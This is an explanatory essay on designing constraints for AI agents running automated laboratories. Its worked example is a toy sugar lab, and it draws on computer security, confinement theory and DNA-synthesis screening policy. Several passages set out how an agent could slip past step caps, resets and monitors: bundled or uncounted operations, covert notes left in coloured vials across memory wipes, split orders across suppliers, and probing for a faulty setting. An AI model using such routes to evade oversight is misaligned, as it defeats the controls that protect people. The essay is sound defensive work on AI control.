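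The safer choice is to count the operations that the laboratory actually carries out, including every pass through a loop. But operations have no natural smallest unit. A chemist would probably call distillation one operation, while Cronin and colleagues break it into four steps, one for each of their primitives. Either count works if the search and the cap both use it. If the evaluator searches sequences of one kind of step and the software counts another, the cap may allow sequences that the search didn't cover. For example, a revised driver in Ren and colleagues' PUDA system could do more per command without changing the agent's step count.

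A cap on the number of steps also needs a limit on how much each step can change. If the agent could choose how much the Concentrate operation evaporates, it could reach 417 g/L in two steps by preparing one vessel and then reducing its contents to 12 mL.

If a loop depends on a measurement, nobody knows in advance how many passes it will take, so the software has to count steps during the run. Because it may reach the cap with a heater on and a vessel half full, it should reserve enough steps to shut down safely.

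### Caps on material and time

Laboratories already work within budgets, but these seldom limit the number of steps. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists limited material, limited time and instrument schedules as the usual constraints, with resource use that varies from one action to another. Resource use is a more natural measure of how much an agent has done than a step count, since pouring from one vessel into another and evaporating for an hour involve different amounts of work.

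Such budgets also avoid the bundling problem. Strong Stock uses 5 grams of sugar, as Prepare does, so a laboratory that never contains more than 5 grams still can't exceed 300 g/L, however the catalog divides the work into entries.

A limit on evaporator time can work in the same way. To exceed 300 g/L, the 5 grams of sugar in each 100 mL portion of stock must end up in less than 16.7 mL, so the evaporator has to remove more than 83.3 mL per portion. At least two portions are needed, so it has to remove more than 166.7 mL in total. At 50 mL per hour, this takes more than three hours and 20 minutes, so a three-hour limit prevents it. The limit has to apply to total machine hours rather than elapsed time, because two evaporators running in parallel would finish in half the time.

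Material and time caps still depend on when the count restarts, as the next table shows for the two-vessel laboratory:

| Cap | Vessels emptied between sessions | Vessels kept between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Six operations per session | Holds | Fails: six operations, then one |
| Six operations in a sample's lineage | Holds | Holds |
| 5 grams of sugar supplied per session | Holds | Fails: the second session supplies another 5 grams |
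| 5 grams of sugar in the laboratory at any time | Holds | Holds |
| Three hours of evaporation per session | Holds | Fails: three hours, then another half hour |
| Three hours of evaporation in a sample's lineage | Holds | Holds |

A time cap can also prevent outcomes that a step cap can't, such as mold growing in sugar water left standing. A rule that nothing stays in a vessel for more than a day would prevent this.

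In the Toronto study, the cap missed part of the work. Liu and colleagues report that the campaign used 20 injections, but another 12 took place outside it and didn't count toward the limit. Eleven of these came before the researcher approved the campaign, and one was a blank run during method development. That was harmless for measurements, but in a laboratory where samples build on each other, 12 uncounted operations would be more than enough to get around a cap of six.

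### Losses along the way

Chemistry itself seems to limit the number of steps, because almost every reaction loses some material. A reaction's yield is the amount of product obtained as a share of the maximum possible from the starting material. If every reaction in a series has a yield of 90 percent, the overall yield is 35 percent after ten reactions and 12 percent after twenty. Errors accumulate in the same way. Cronin and colleagues calculate that if each joining step has a 5 percent chance of error, fewer than 40 percent of the molecules are free of errors after 20 steps.

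Šiaučiulis and colleagues ran automated three-reaction sequences with overall yields of 46 to 77 percent, or an average of about 77 to 92 percent per reaction. At those rates, a ten-reaction sequence would have an overall yield of 8 to 42 percent.

But these losses are a weak barrier against anyone with enough supplies. At 90 percent per reaction, somebody who wants the same final amount after twenty reactions can start with about eight times as much material. Purification removes flawed product between steps, though it loses a little more material, and error correction can repeat a failed step. The losses become a real obstacle only when material is capped, since the agent then can't make up for them by starting with more.

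Material losses also do not prevent some kinds of outcome. Suppose Combine always leaves a tenth of the poured liquid behind. At step 5 of the sugar sequence, vessel A then receives 45 mL instead of 50 and holds 95 mL, still at 100 g/L. Two Concentrates leave 23.75 mL at 400 g/L. The agent ends up with slightly less solution at the same strength, because the lost liquid had the same sugar concentration as the rest.

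### The cost to ordinary work

A step cap hinders some kinds of work more than others, and it can hinder measurement very little. Liu and colleagues replayed the data from their 28-well plate in a simulation that limited how many wells the agent could measure. The agent found the best well in every campaign that allowed eight or more measurements, typically at about the seventh, whereas a random order would take 14.5 on average. With a cap of eight, the agent would still have found the best well while leaving most of the plate unmeasured.

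A cap on steps would restrict chemical synthesis much more. Cronin and colleagues needed 13 and 18 operations for two single-reaction procedures. If those counts are typical, three reactions would take about 40 to 55 operations, so a cap of 20 would allow one reaction and usually rule out a second. *Convergence of multiple synthetic paradigms in a universally programmable chemical synthesis machine* reports about 8,500 operations, built from 22 distinct steps, on a system that could perform 17 different reactions. The average of about 500 operations for each kind of reaction is probably so high because the count includes repeats and smaller actions.

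A cap that permits ordinary chemistry therefore leaves too many sequences to check one by one. With 22 operations to choose from, there are about 280 quadrillion sequences of 13 steps, and 13 steps are enough for only the shorter of those two single-reaction procedures. The evaluator still has to merge states or use a coarser model.

Length is also a poor guide to whether a sequence is harmful. In the sugar laboratory, making 100 mL at 150 g/L takes at least nine steps, because it needs three portions of stock. The product is only half as strong as the limit allows, and the agent can make it without exceeding the limit at any step. A cap of six steps forbids this sequence, and any cap high enough to permit it also permits the seven-step sequence that reaches 400 g/L.

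### Counting fragments in computer security

Computer security researchers have tried to separate harmful sequences from ordinary ones by their length. Return-oriented programming, the attack that chains together short fragments of trusted code, tends to run many very short fragments in a row, while normal programs usually run longer stretches of code between jumps. Two defenses, kBouncer and ROPecker, therefore counted consecutive short fragments and raised an alarm when there were too many.

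kBouncer raised an alarm at eight consecutive fragments of at most 20 instructions each, and ROPecker at eleven fragments of at most six. Measurements gave some support for each limit. In the normal programs measured for ROPecker, no chain was longer than ten fragments, while the shortest attack collected had 17, so any alarm level from 11 to 16 would have separated the two groups. For kBouncer, almost 80,000 checks of normal programs found no chain longer than five. But when every function call was examined, and not only the sensitive ones that kBouncer checks, the longest normal chain had nine fragments, which is above its alarm level of eight.

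In *Size Does Matter*, Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2014) asked, "What is “too many” and how short is “short”?" and concluded that the right values are difficult to determine. They demonstrated on Internet Explorer that an attack could get past the existing limits, although the limits made attacks harder. Stricter settings risked treating normal programs as attacks. ROPecker's data showed a real gap between normal programs and the attacks people had written so far, but nothing prevented somebody from writing a different attack.

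The two questions also apply to a laboratory, where a catalog's author has to choose how many steps to allow and how large to make each step. The designers of those defenses had to estimate the shortest possible attack from examples, but a search of a small catalog can find the shortest harmful sequence exactly. A cap one step below that length is provably safe if the model is accurate and steps are counted per sample. Even then, the cap may forbid useful work, as the nine-step sugar solution shows.

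Some later defenses were designed to set better limits. *ROPocop Techreport* describes a tool that learns a limit for each program by observing it in advance, because programs differ too much for a single limit to suit them all. The more important change was to stop relying on length. Modern processors can keep a "shadow stack", a protected second copy of the addresses to which routines should return. Pulapaka (2020) explains in *Understanding Hardware-enforced Stack Protection* that the processor compares the two copies at every return and that Windows ends the program at the first mismatch, however short the chain.

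This protection is now in ordinary use. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) describes shadow stacks as operational in commodity x86-64 systems, and Tharwani (2026), in *A technical deep dive into Intel CET Implementation in Linux*, covers their use in production. Windows can also use them to protect its kernel, the core of the operating system, but the option is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Kernel Mode Hardware-enforced Stack Protection*. Some legitimate drivers change their own return addresses and don't work with it. When its Chrome browser adopted shadow stacks, Google (2021) expected attackers to adapt.

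A shadow stack can be so strict because a correct return is easy to define, as the program goes back to where the call came from. A laboratory has no ready-made definition of a correct next step, so someone has to decide what each operation may leave behind and which operations may use it.

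## Limiting what passes from one step to the next

An operation can build on an earlier one only if something passes between them. In the seven-step sugar sequence, that was the concentrated solution left in one vessel while the agent worked on the other. If nothing like it remains for the next operation, the agent can't reach 400 g/L.

### Five ways to carry something over

Carried state, the part of the state that one operation leaves behind for a later one, can take several routes through a laboratory:

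| Channel | Example in the sugar laboratory | What it takes to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Concentrated solution waiting in vessel B | Emptying every vessel into waste that no operation can draw from |
| Instrument settings and residues | Syrup left in a tube, or an evaporator still set to a longer run | Rinsing everything and restoring every setting |
| Measurement data | A recorded volume that a later check relies on | Restoring the database along with the vessels |
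| The AI system's own memory | The knowledge that topping up a vessel lets Concentrate run again | Starting a new copy of the system with no notes |
| Things that leave and return | A bottle that a customer receives and sends back as a new sample | Refusing outside material, or assuming the worst about it |

Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty with computer programs. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to keep the data from the program's owner. The program could store the data until the owner calls the program, write it to a file or send it in a message. It could also encode the data in the bill that the owner receives, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can read the data from the slowdowns. Lampson calls this last route a covert channel,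 because nobody intended it to carry information.

Lampson concludes that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. If it also never calls another program, it can't leak, but he considers a ban on such calls impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. A more realistic rule lets the program call others if each is either trusted or confined in the same way. Somebody then has to find and block every channel for leaks in the trusted programs, and Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

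A laboratory can limit the passage of materials more easily than the passage of information. A bill can't carry sugar, for example, and weighing can show whether the 5 grams that went into a vessel came out again as product and waste. Information can pass through almost anything, including the materials. The Glasgow group's vial computer had a row of eight vials with four possible contents each, which is enough to store 16 bits. An agent whose memory is wiped every night could use colored water in such vials to leave itself a short note.

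### What a full reset guarantees

Suppose the laboratory returns to one approved state, *S*, after every operation, and nothing else carries over. Let *R*(*o*) be the set of all states that can occur while operation *o* runs from *S*, including the final state. Then every state that occurs during a sequence *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, except during the resets, is in one of the sets *R*(*o*₁), *R*(*o*₂), …, *R*(*o*ₙ).

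The first operation starts from *S*, so it can only reach states in *R*(*o*₁). The reset returns the laboratory to *S*, so the second operation also starts from *S* and can only reach states in *R*(*o*₂). The same argument applies to each later operation, so a sequence of any length can reach only states that single operations can reach.

For the sugar laboratory, let *S* be the state in which vessel A holds 100 mL of fresh stock and vessel B is empty. The agent can prepare B, pour A into B or discard A, and none of these produces a solution stronger than 50 g/L. Concentrating A leaves 50 mL at 100 g/L, which the reset then replaces with fresh stock. The maximum concentration therefore falls to 100 g/L, however many steps the agent takes and however much sugar it has.

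That is the figure the reviewers measured when they tested Concentrate on fresh stock. Their test was inadequate for the original laboratory, but it is the right test for a laboratory that resets, because there Concentrate is only ever used on fresh stock. Resetting also saves the reviewers a lot of work, because they no longer need to check sequences. They only need to check the reset and each operation with all its allowed inputs.

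The choice of *S* matters, though. If both vessels are empty in the approved state, only Prepare ever has an effect, so the laboratory can make only stock.

### What breaks the guarantee

No real reset returns a laboratory to exactly the same state. If the technician leaves 1 mL of the 100 g/L product in vessel A before topping it up with stock, the vessel starts at 50.5 g/L and Concentrate takes it to 101 g/L. With repetition, the concentration levels off just above 101 g/L. To get past 300 g/L this way, the technician would have to leave more than 40 of the 50 mL behind every time.

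The reviewers can allow for such residues by treating *S* as a range of states and checking each operation from every state in the range. The reset then only has to bring the laboratory back inside the range. This works for sugar because fresh stock dilutes whatever remains, but it wouldn't work for mold, since a few cells that survive the rinse can grow back.

Settings that carry over from one step to the next are easier to overlook than syrup that does. Suppose the catalog has a new operation that sets how much water the evaporator removes, and the reset replaces the vessels but doesn't change the evaporator's setting. The agent sets it to 90 percent, which doesn't change any solution. The next Concentrate then turns 100 mL of fresh stock into 10 mL at 500 g/L. Reviewers who tested the two operations separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

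A customer can defeat even a perfect reset by combining samples outside the laboratory. If the laboratory ships 50 mL at 100 g/L twice, the customer can mix the two and send them back as a new 100 mL sample. One Concentrate operation then gives 200 g/L, and repeating the process with that product gives 400 g/L. The laboratory was clean before each operation, but it was not in the approved state, because the state includes the sample. Lampson's rule about calling other programs also applies to a second laboratory that can send material back. That laboratory must either have the same limits or be trusted by the catalog author.

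### What the agent still knows

Replacing the materials between steps does not remove the data an agent has from earlier steps. In OpenAI's protein experiments, each round used new reactions, so mainly data passed from one round to the next, and that was enough for GPT-5 to lower the cost of the protein.

If the reviewers have checked every input of every operation, this knowledge doesn't let the agent reach any new physical state, because the agent could have chosen the same input without it. But reviewers often test only a sample of the inputs. Suppose Concentrate has a dial with 1,000 settings, and a fault at one of them makes it remove nearly all the water. An agent trying settings in random order would need about 500 runs on average to find the fault. If each result also shows whether the faulty setting is higher or lower, an agent that remembers the results needs at most ten runs, because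 each one halves the range.

An excluded outcome can also be knowledge. For example, a drinks company might send the laboratory a syrup with a secret recipe, and the agent might be permitted to measure one ingredient per session. Cleaning the instruments between sessions would not protect the recipe, because the agent could combine the results to work it out.

Starting each session with a new copy of the system helps, as long as the copy has no access to saved notes, earlier logs or sample names that the previous copy chose. But the system can then no longer learn from its earlier results, which is most of what makes an AI experimenter useful. For channels that are impractical to close, Lampson suggests limiting how much information they carry. If the software reported only yes or no after each run, five runs could narrow 1,000 settings to about 30 at best. An agent doing ordinary optimization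 would also learn much more slowly.

### The price of starting afresh

A full reset costs almost nothing when the experiments are independent of each other, as the Toronto agent's measurements were.

Most multi-step research needs the products of earlier steps. A chemist who makes a compound in three reactions uses the product of the first in the second, and a reset between them would discard it. If a reset is required between entries, the catalog can offer the synthesis only as a single entry, and somebody has to review dozens of operations together, as with the whole protocols on Ginkgo's menu.

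Listing every complete sequence also makes the catalog grow quickly. If a laboratory wants ten versions of each of three reactions, it can list 30 protocols and let products pass between them, or it can list 1,000 complete three-step protocols. The longer list is safer because a reviewer has seen every combination, but few laboratories would have the resources to review it. Most catalog authors will therefore want to let some things pass between protocols and limit the rest.

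### Storing fewer samples

One compromise is to forbid storing intermediates. The agent may take a single sample through any number of operations, but it must finish or discard that sample before starting another. The sugar laboratory then behaves as if it had one vessel, and the search with one vessel showed that the concentration can never exceed 200 g/L.

This rule also blocks some harmless work. For example, it blocks the nine-step sequence that makes 100 mL at 150 g/L, because every way to make that solution involves setting one portion aside while the agent prepares another.

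The author could instead cap the number of stored samples, but in the sugar laboratory even one is too many, because it lets the agent reach 400 g/L and, with enough stock, 600 g/L.

A cap on storage is weak in general because each extra storage place doubles what the agent can assemble. Suppose a product needs eight portions, and the agent must join them into pairs, the pairs into fours, and the two fours into the product. While the agent makes the eighth portion, it has to store only three things: the first four portions joined together, the next two joined together, and the seventh. Sixteen portions need four storage places, and a thousand need only ten. A cap therefore works best at zero, or when the author has searched the states with exactly that many samples.

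### Labels that follow a sample

A label can limit what the agent does with a sample without limiting how many samples it keeps. In the sugar laboratory, the software could label fresh stock 0 and add 1 to a solution's label each time the agent uses Concentrate on it. When the agent combines two solutions, the mixture would get the larger of their labels. The software would refuse to run Concentrate on anything labelled 2.

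No solution can then exceed 200 g/L, because a solution with the label *k* is never stronger than 50 × 2^*k* g/L. Fresh stock is 50 g/L, which is within this bound. Concentrate doubles the strength but also raises the label by 1, so the bound still holds. A mixture is never stronger than its stronger ingredient, and its label is at least as large as that ingredient's. The rule works with any number of vessels and any amount of stock.

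When two samples merge, a count of all the operations in the new sample's lineage has to include both branches, as described earlier. Here the larger of the two numbers is enough, because mixing two solutions doesn't make either one stronger. The right way to merge labels therefore depends on which outcome the author wants to exclude.

The label rule is also less restrictive than a cap of six steps. It blocks the last step of the seven-step sequence but permits all nine steps of the sequence that makes the 150 g/L solution. However, it refuses some harmless requests. The 150 g/L solution ends up with the label 2, so the agent can't concentrate it to 300 g/L, even though the limit allows solutions up to 300 g/L. This happens because the label records the most concentrated part of the sample's history and doesn't reflect the weaker solution that diluted it.

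If an instrument can easily measure the concentration, the software can use the measurement instead of a label. Labels are more useful for facts that no sensor in the laboratory can detect, such as which customer supplied a sample or whether it ever touched salt. They work only if every sample made from a labeled one inherits its labels, including both halves when the agent splits a sample. A returning bottle has no reliable label, so the software should give it the most restrictive label.

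### Rules that remember the past

Labels can also apply to the agent or the equipment, so that past use determines present access. Financial firms have long needed rules like this, for example to stop an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans from advising its competitor. Brewer and Nash made this rule precise in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

Each company's files form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. The computer records which files each analyst has opened. An analyst may open a file if they have already opened files from the same company, or if they have not opened any files in that conflict class. They can therefore choose any company first in each class, but after that they cannot open files from its competitors.

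A laboratory that must never mix sugar with salt could apply the rule to its vessels. A new vessel may take either, but once it has held one, it can never receive the other, so nobody has to assign vessels in advance. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. By the same reasoning, a laboratory with five mutually incompatible materials needs at least five vessels.

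Checking each analyst's own history isn't enough. Suppose one analyst may see files from Oil Company A and a bank, while another may see files from Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies oil data into the bank's files, the second can read it there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. A shared rinse bottle could spread salt between vessels in the same way. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar an analyst who can read one company's confidential data from writing to another company's files. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) objects that this rule lets each user write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's version prevents the indirect flow by updating the conflicts as information moves and adding access restrictions to match.

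The history must also cover all the programs or agents acting for the same person or customer. Brewer and Nash warn that if the computer kept a separate history for each program, one person could use two programs to open two competitors' files. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992) likewise distinguishes human users from the programs that act for them. One customer may run dozens of AI agents that share notes, so the laboratory should keep a single history for all of them.

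A similar choice arises in programming platforms such as Java. Before a sensitive action, they usually check whether all the routines in the chain that are still running have permission for it. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007) explain that this check misses code that has finished but has influenced what happens next. The laboratory equivalent is an earlier operation that left its product in a vessel.

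Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, proposed instead basing permissions on all the code that has run. As Banerjee and Naumann describe the scheme, running a piece of code can reduce a program's permissions but not add to them. This is safe, but Pistoia and colleagues point out that it may stop authorized code from running. An agent that once handled an untrusted sample could lose permissions it needs for unrelated work the next day.

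### How much history to keep

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it records which events have happened, but not their order or number. That record is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall policy, which depends only on which files a person has opened.

Fong proves that a monitor that records only which events have occurred, and not their order, can't enforce every policy. For example, a policy might permit four events only in the orders *abcd* and *badc*. The monitor's record is the same after *ab* as after *ba*, so it can't distinguish the case where *c* should come next from the case where *d* should. If it permits both correct orders, it must also permit *abdc* and *bacd*.

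Such a monitor also fails on the sugar sequence, for the same reason. By the end of step 5, the agent has prepared both vessels, concentrated both and combined them. Step 6 concentrates vessel A again, which adds nothing to the list because Concentrate A is already on it. When the agent requests Concentrate A at step 7, the monitor therefore has the same record as before step 6. It must refuse both requests or neither, although the first gives a harmless 200 g/L and the second gives 400 g/L.

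This monitor could still enforce the limit by blocking evaporation in any vessel that has ever received a Combine. But a single Combine would then rule out evaporation in that vessel permanently, even after Discard had emptied it. Fong shows that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can erase certain events from its record. In the sugar laboratory, the monitor could clear a vessel's history whenever the vessel is empty and clean. Some policies still cannot be enforced, whichever events the monitor erases.

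Numbering the events solves the problem because a list with entries such as "Concentrate A, step 6" preserves their order. A processor can't keep such a list for long because it runs billions of instructions per second. But a laboratory may run only a few thousand operations a day, so it has little reason not to keep the full record.

A monitor with no memory is at the other extreme. It returns the same result for the same request every time, as does a validator like PUDA's that checks only names, types and ranges. This is enough for a laboratory that resets fully before each operation, because nothing that happened earlier can affect the next one.

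### When the history is spread across suppliers

When an agent is allowed to order materials from outside, its suppliers hold part of the record of what it has done. The main real example is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order for researchers. These companies screen the requests for sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. Orders that are acceptable separately can add up to something that requires review.

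Suppliers have kept records since they began to organize their own screening. The protocol that an industry consortium adopted in 2009 included record keeping, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Under the American government's 2024 framework, which attached conditions to its research funding, suppliers had to keep screening records for at least three years (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). The same guide lists a requirement, due in October 2026, to consider a customer's orders over time together.

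The White House replaced that framework on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violations can cost an institution its funding. The rules do not apply to privately funded buyers.

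Keeping records for longer helps investigators trace a problem, but it doesn't prevent one unless somebody compares the orders before they ship. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from scientists, technologists and former officials, calls on lawmakers to require suppliers to screen sequences and customers before shipping. It also calls for suppliers to record orders so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening, even when none of the sequences would have raised concern on its own. The letter adds that people who know their orders are traceable are less likely to misuse them.

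Comparing orders across suppliers is harder because each company sees only its own orders, and a customer's designs may be trade secrets. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists a duty to support "privacy-preserving split-order detection", along with audits and fines of up to $750,000. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's supporters include several DNA suppliers and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs the cloud laboratory that GPT-5 used.

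The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a central screening system that would examine orders together. It also proposes that the government register the owners of sensitive laboratory equipment and track transfers, a form of lineage label for machines. A central system would have the most complete history of orders, but it would also hold many companies' confidential designs in one place, so it would need strict confinement of its own.

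None of these proposals is law yet. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a similar one in the House and pass the result early in the next Congress, so that the rules cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers. A record that covers only American suppliers misses whatever a customer orders abroad. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have efforts of their own. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements may spread without a treaty, because suppliers elsewhere want access to the American market.

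## Rules on which operation may be applied to what

A composition rule permits or forbids an operation according to what came before it or what it would act on. Unlike resets and step caps, such a rule need not limit what an agent can store or how long it can work. Whether it succeeds depends on what it refers to. In the sugar laboratory, a rule about the order of operations fails, a rule about the sample's history is stricter than necessary, and a rule about the sample's present state works.

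### Three rules for the sugar laboratory

An order rule that forbids running Concentrate directly after Combine would not prevent this outcome. The seven-step sequence ends with Combine, Concentrate, Concentrate, so the rule blocks step 6. But Combine has just emptied vessel B, so the agent can prepare B and then concentrate A twice. Vessel A again ends up with 25 mL at 400 g/L, after eight steps instead of seven. An agent that routinely refills empty vessels would get around the rule by accident.

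A longer gap doesn't help. If the rule forbids Concentrate for three operations after a Combine, the agent can prepare B, discard the contents and prepare it again. A rule that checks only the last operation on the same vessel is better. It works in this catalog because the agent can only pour a mixture again or discard it. It would stop working if somebody added a harmless operation such as Stir, which would then count as the last operation.

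A lineage rule avoids this problem by forbidding Concentrate on any combined sample. The software marks every mixture, much as it would with the labels described earlier, and stirring doesn't remove the mark. An uncombined solution is fresh stock that has been through Concentrate at most twice, so it is at 50, 100 or 200 g/L. Mixing these solutions can't raise the concentration above 200 g/L, regardless of the number of vessels or the amount of stock.

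But the lineage rule also blocks harmless work. Pouring 50 mL at 100 g/L into 25 mL at 200 g/L gives 75 mL at 133 g/L. One Concentrate would take this to 267 g/L, which is within the limit, but the rule forbids it. The rule also blocks the nine-step route to 100 mL at 150 g/L, because that route includes concentrating a mixture. The agent can still make that solution in ten steps by concentrating each portion separately.

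A state rule depends only on what is in the vessel now. For example, a rule might allow Concentrate only at 150 g/L or less. This rule permits step 6 of the sequence, which starts at 100 g/L, and forbids step 7, which starts at 200 g/L. It also permits the 267 g/L solution, because it forbids only steps that would themselves cross the limit.

| Rule | What the software must track | Strongest solution the agent can make | Work within the limit that it blocks |
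|---|---|---|---|
| Never Concentrate directly after Combine | The last operation | No maximum on paper, given enough stock | Concentrating a weak mixture straight away |
| Never Concentrate a combined sample | Whether each sample is a mixture | 200 g/L | Any solution between 200 and 300 g/L |
| Concentrate only at 150 g/L or less | The concentration in each vessel | 300 g/L | None |

### Order rules in computer security

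Computer security has long dealt with rules about the order of operations. Attackers can take over a program by making it run its own trusted code in an unintended order. In 2005 researchers proposed preventing this by enforcing the intended order, an approach called control-flow integrity. Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe its ideal form in *Out Of Control*. An analyst maps every jump the programmer intended and gives each destination an identifier. When a jump's destination isn't fixed in advance, the program checks the destination's identifier before jumping.

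The checks could add 25 to 50 percent to a program's running time, and a complete map was often impossible to obtain for commercial software. Less demanding versions gave many destinations the same identifier, which permitted jumps the programmer never intended. *Stitching the Gadgets* (Davi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2014) showed that attackers could still build any computation from these jumps.

Even the ideal form has a gap, because the map doesn't record how the program reached its current position. If two routines both call a third, the map allows the third to return to either of them, regardless of which one called it. A map of which laboratory operation may follow which would have a similar gap. It would have to allow Concentrate after Concentrate, because that is harmless on fresh stock, so it would also allow the same pair on a mixture at 100 g/L.

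### A proof that covers every sequence

A short proof by induction shows that the state rule works for sequences of any length. Let *V* be the milliliters of liquid in a vessel and *m* the grams of sugar. A concentration of at most 300 g/L means *m* ≤ 0.3*V*. The claim is that every vessel always satisfies this condition.

It holds at the start, when both vessels are empty and *m* and *V* are zero. Now suppose that it holds after some number of operations, and consider each operation that could come next:

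- Prepare puts 5 grams in 100 mL, and 5 is less than 30.
- Discard returns both numbers to zero.
- Combine adds two vessels that each satisfy the condition. If *m*₁ ≤ 0.3*V*₁ and *m*₂ ≤ 0.3*V*₂, then *m*₁ + *m*₂ ≤ 0.3(*V*₁ + *V*₂).
- Concentrate may run only at 150 g/L or less, so *m* ≤ 0.15*V*. Afterwards the volume is *V*/2, and 0.15*V* is the same as 0.3(*V*/2). The concentration rises steadily while the water evaporates, so it doesn't exceed the limit partway through either.

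The condition therefore also holds after the next operation. Since it holds at the start, it holds after any number of operations.

The same argument works for any catalog. No permitted sequence reaches an excluded outcome if there is a condition that

1. holds in the starting state,
2. still holds after every permitted operation, if it held before, and
3. is false in every excluded state.

Computer scientists call a condition with the first two properties an invariant. With an invariant, the reviewer checks each operation once and doesn't have to consider sequences. The sugar proof takes four short checks, whereas the exhaustive search described earlier might never finish if the stock is unlimited. The proof holds for any amount of stock and any number of vessels.

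It is also easy to extend. Suppose somebody proposes a new operation, Sweeten, that stirs 5 grams of dry sugar into a vessel. Ignoring the small change in volume, Sweeten would take 50 mL at 250 g/L to 350 g/L, so it fails the second test. If its author adds a precondition that the result must not exceed 300 g/L, Sweeten passes, and nobody has to repeat the other four checks.

Finding a suitable condition can be difficult because some true statements fail the second test. In the original one-vessel laboratory, which has no rule about concentration, the agent can never exceed 200 g/L, so "never above 300 g/L" is true. It still fails as an invariant because the test also covers states that never occur. One such state, a vessel with 50 mL at 200 g/L, satisfies the condition, but Concentrate would turn it into 25 mL at 400 g/L.

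The stronger condition behind the earlier estimate of 250 g/L solves this problem. Under this condition, the vessel never contains more than 5 grams of sugar and always holds at least 20 mL unless it is empty. Every operation preserves both limits. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that a catalog is unsafe, because the reviewer may only need a better condition.

### What a monitor can enforce

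The proof assumes that some part of the laboratory's software refuses Concentrate when the solution is too strong. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce by watching each step a system is about to take and halting the system before a violation.

Schneider describes the monitor as a security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a table that lists the steps allowed in each state and the state that follows each step. If the table has no entry for the system's next step in the current state, the monitor halts the system. For example, a policy that a program may not send messages after reading a file needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no entry for sending.

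The automaton for the sugar rule has a state for every combination of volumes and grams, which is too many to draw. Schneider's alternative is to store the state in variables and write each entry as a condition followed by an update. The entry for Concentrate would be "if *V* ≥ 40 and *m* ≤ 0.15*V*, set *V* to *V*/2". The condition and update are the operation's precondition and effect, so an author who has described the catalog properly has already written most of the monitor.

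A monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. It has information only about the steps so far, and it can't allow a violation that later steps might make up for, because the run might end before they happen. The 300 g/L limit is a safety property, but a promise that every customer will eventually receive a result is not, because the result could still arrive however long a customer has waited.

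Rules about what an agent may learn are not safety properties either. In the earlier example of a drinks company's secret recipe, whether a measurement gives away the recipe depends on what the instrument would have shown for a different recipe. A monitor that watches a single run cannot check this, so it can enforce only a stricter rule, such as a ban on measuring the syrup.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing and the wait can still exceed the limit. The same problem arises in a laboratory with a rule that nothing may stay in a vessel for more than a day. A monitor that can only refuse requests cannot have the sugar water removed before it grows mold.

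Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor detects every way of doing the forbidden thing. A policy about sending messages fails if programmers forget some obscure way to send one. In the sugar laboratory, a rule about Concentrate doesn't cover a warm plate that slowly dries out an open vessel. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's variables, because the rule is reliable only if they are accurate.

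### Events that nobody can prevent

Refusing requests does not prevent events that nobody requested. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, by Ramadge and Wonham, sets out a control theory that accounts for such events in factories, communication networks and similar systems. It divides events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down. The supervisor monitors events and determines at each point which controllable ones to permit.

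*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) deals with requirements that permit an event only when the system's state satisfies a condition. The 150 g/L rule has this form.

A supervisor that forbids everything it can is often safe but useless. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) explain that the theory's goal is therefore to find the least restrictive supervisor, the one that permits as much as possible within the limits.

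Let *L* be the set of all sequences of events that can physically happen, *K* the set that the supervisor means to allow, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. If *K* includes the beginnings of all its sequences, a supervisor can achieve exactly *K* when

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*.

If an event that nobody can prevent could follow an allowed sequence, the sequence that includes that event must be allowed too. Ramadge and Wonham prove that if the author's first choice of *K* fails this test, it has a single largest part that passes, although that part may be empty. This part exists because the union of any two sets that pass also passes.

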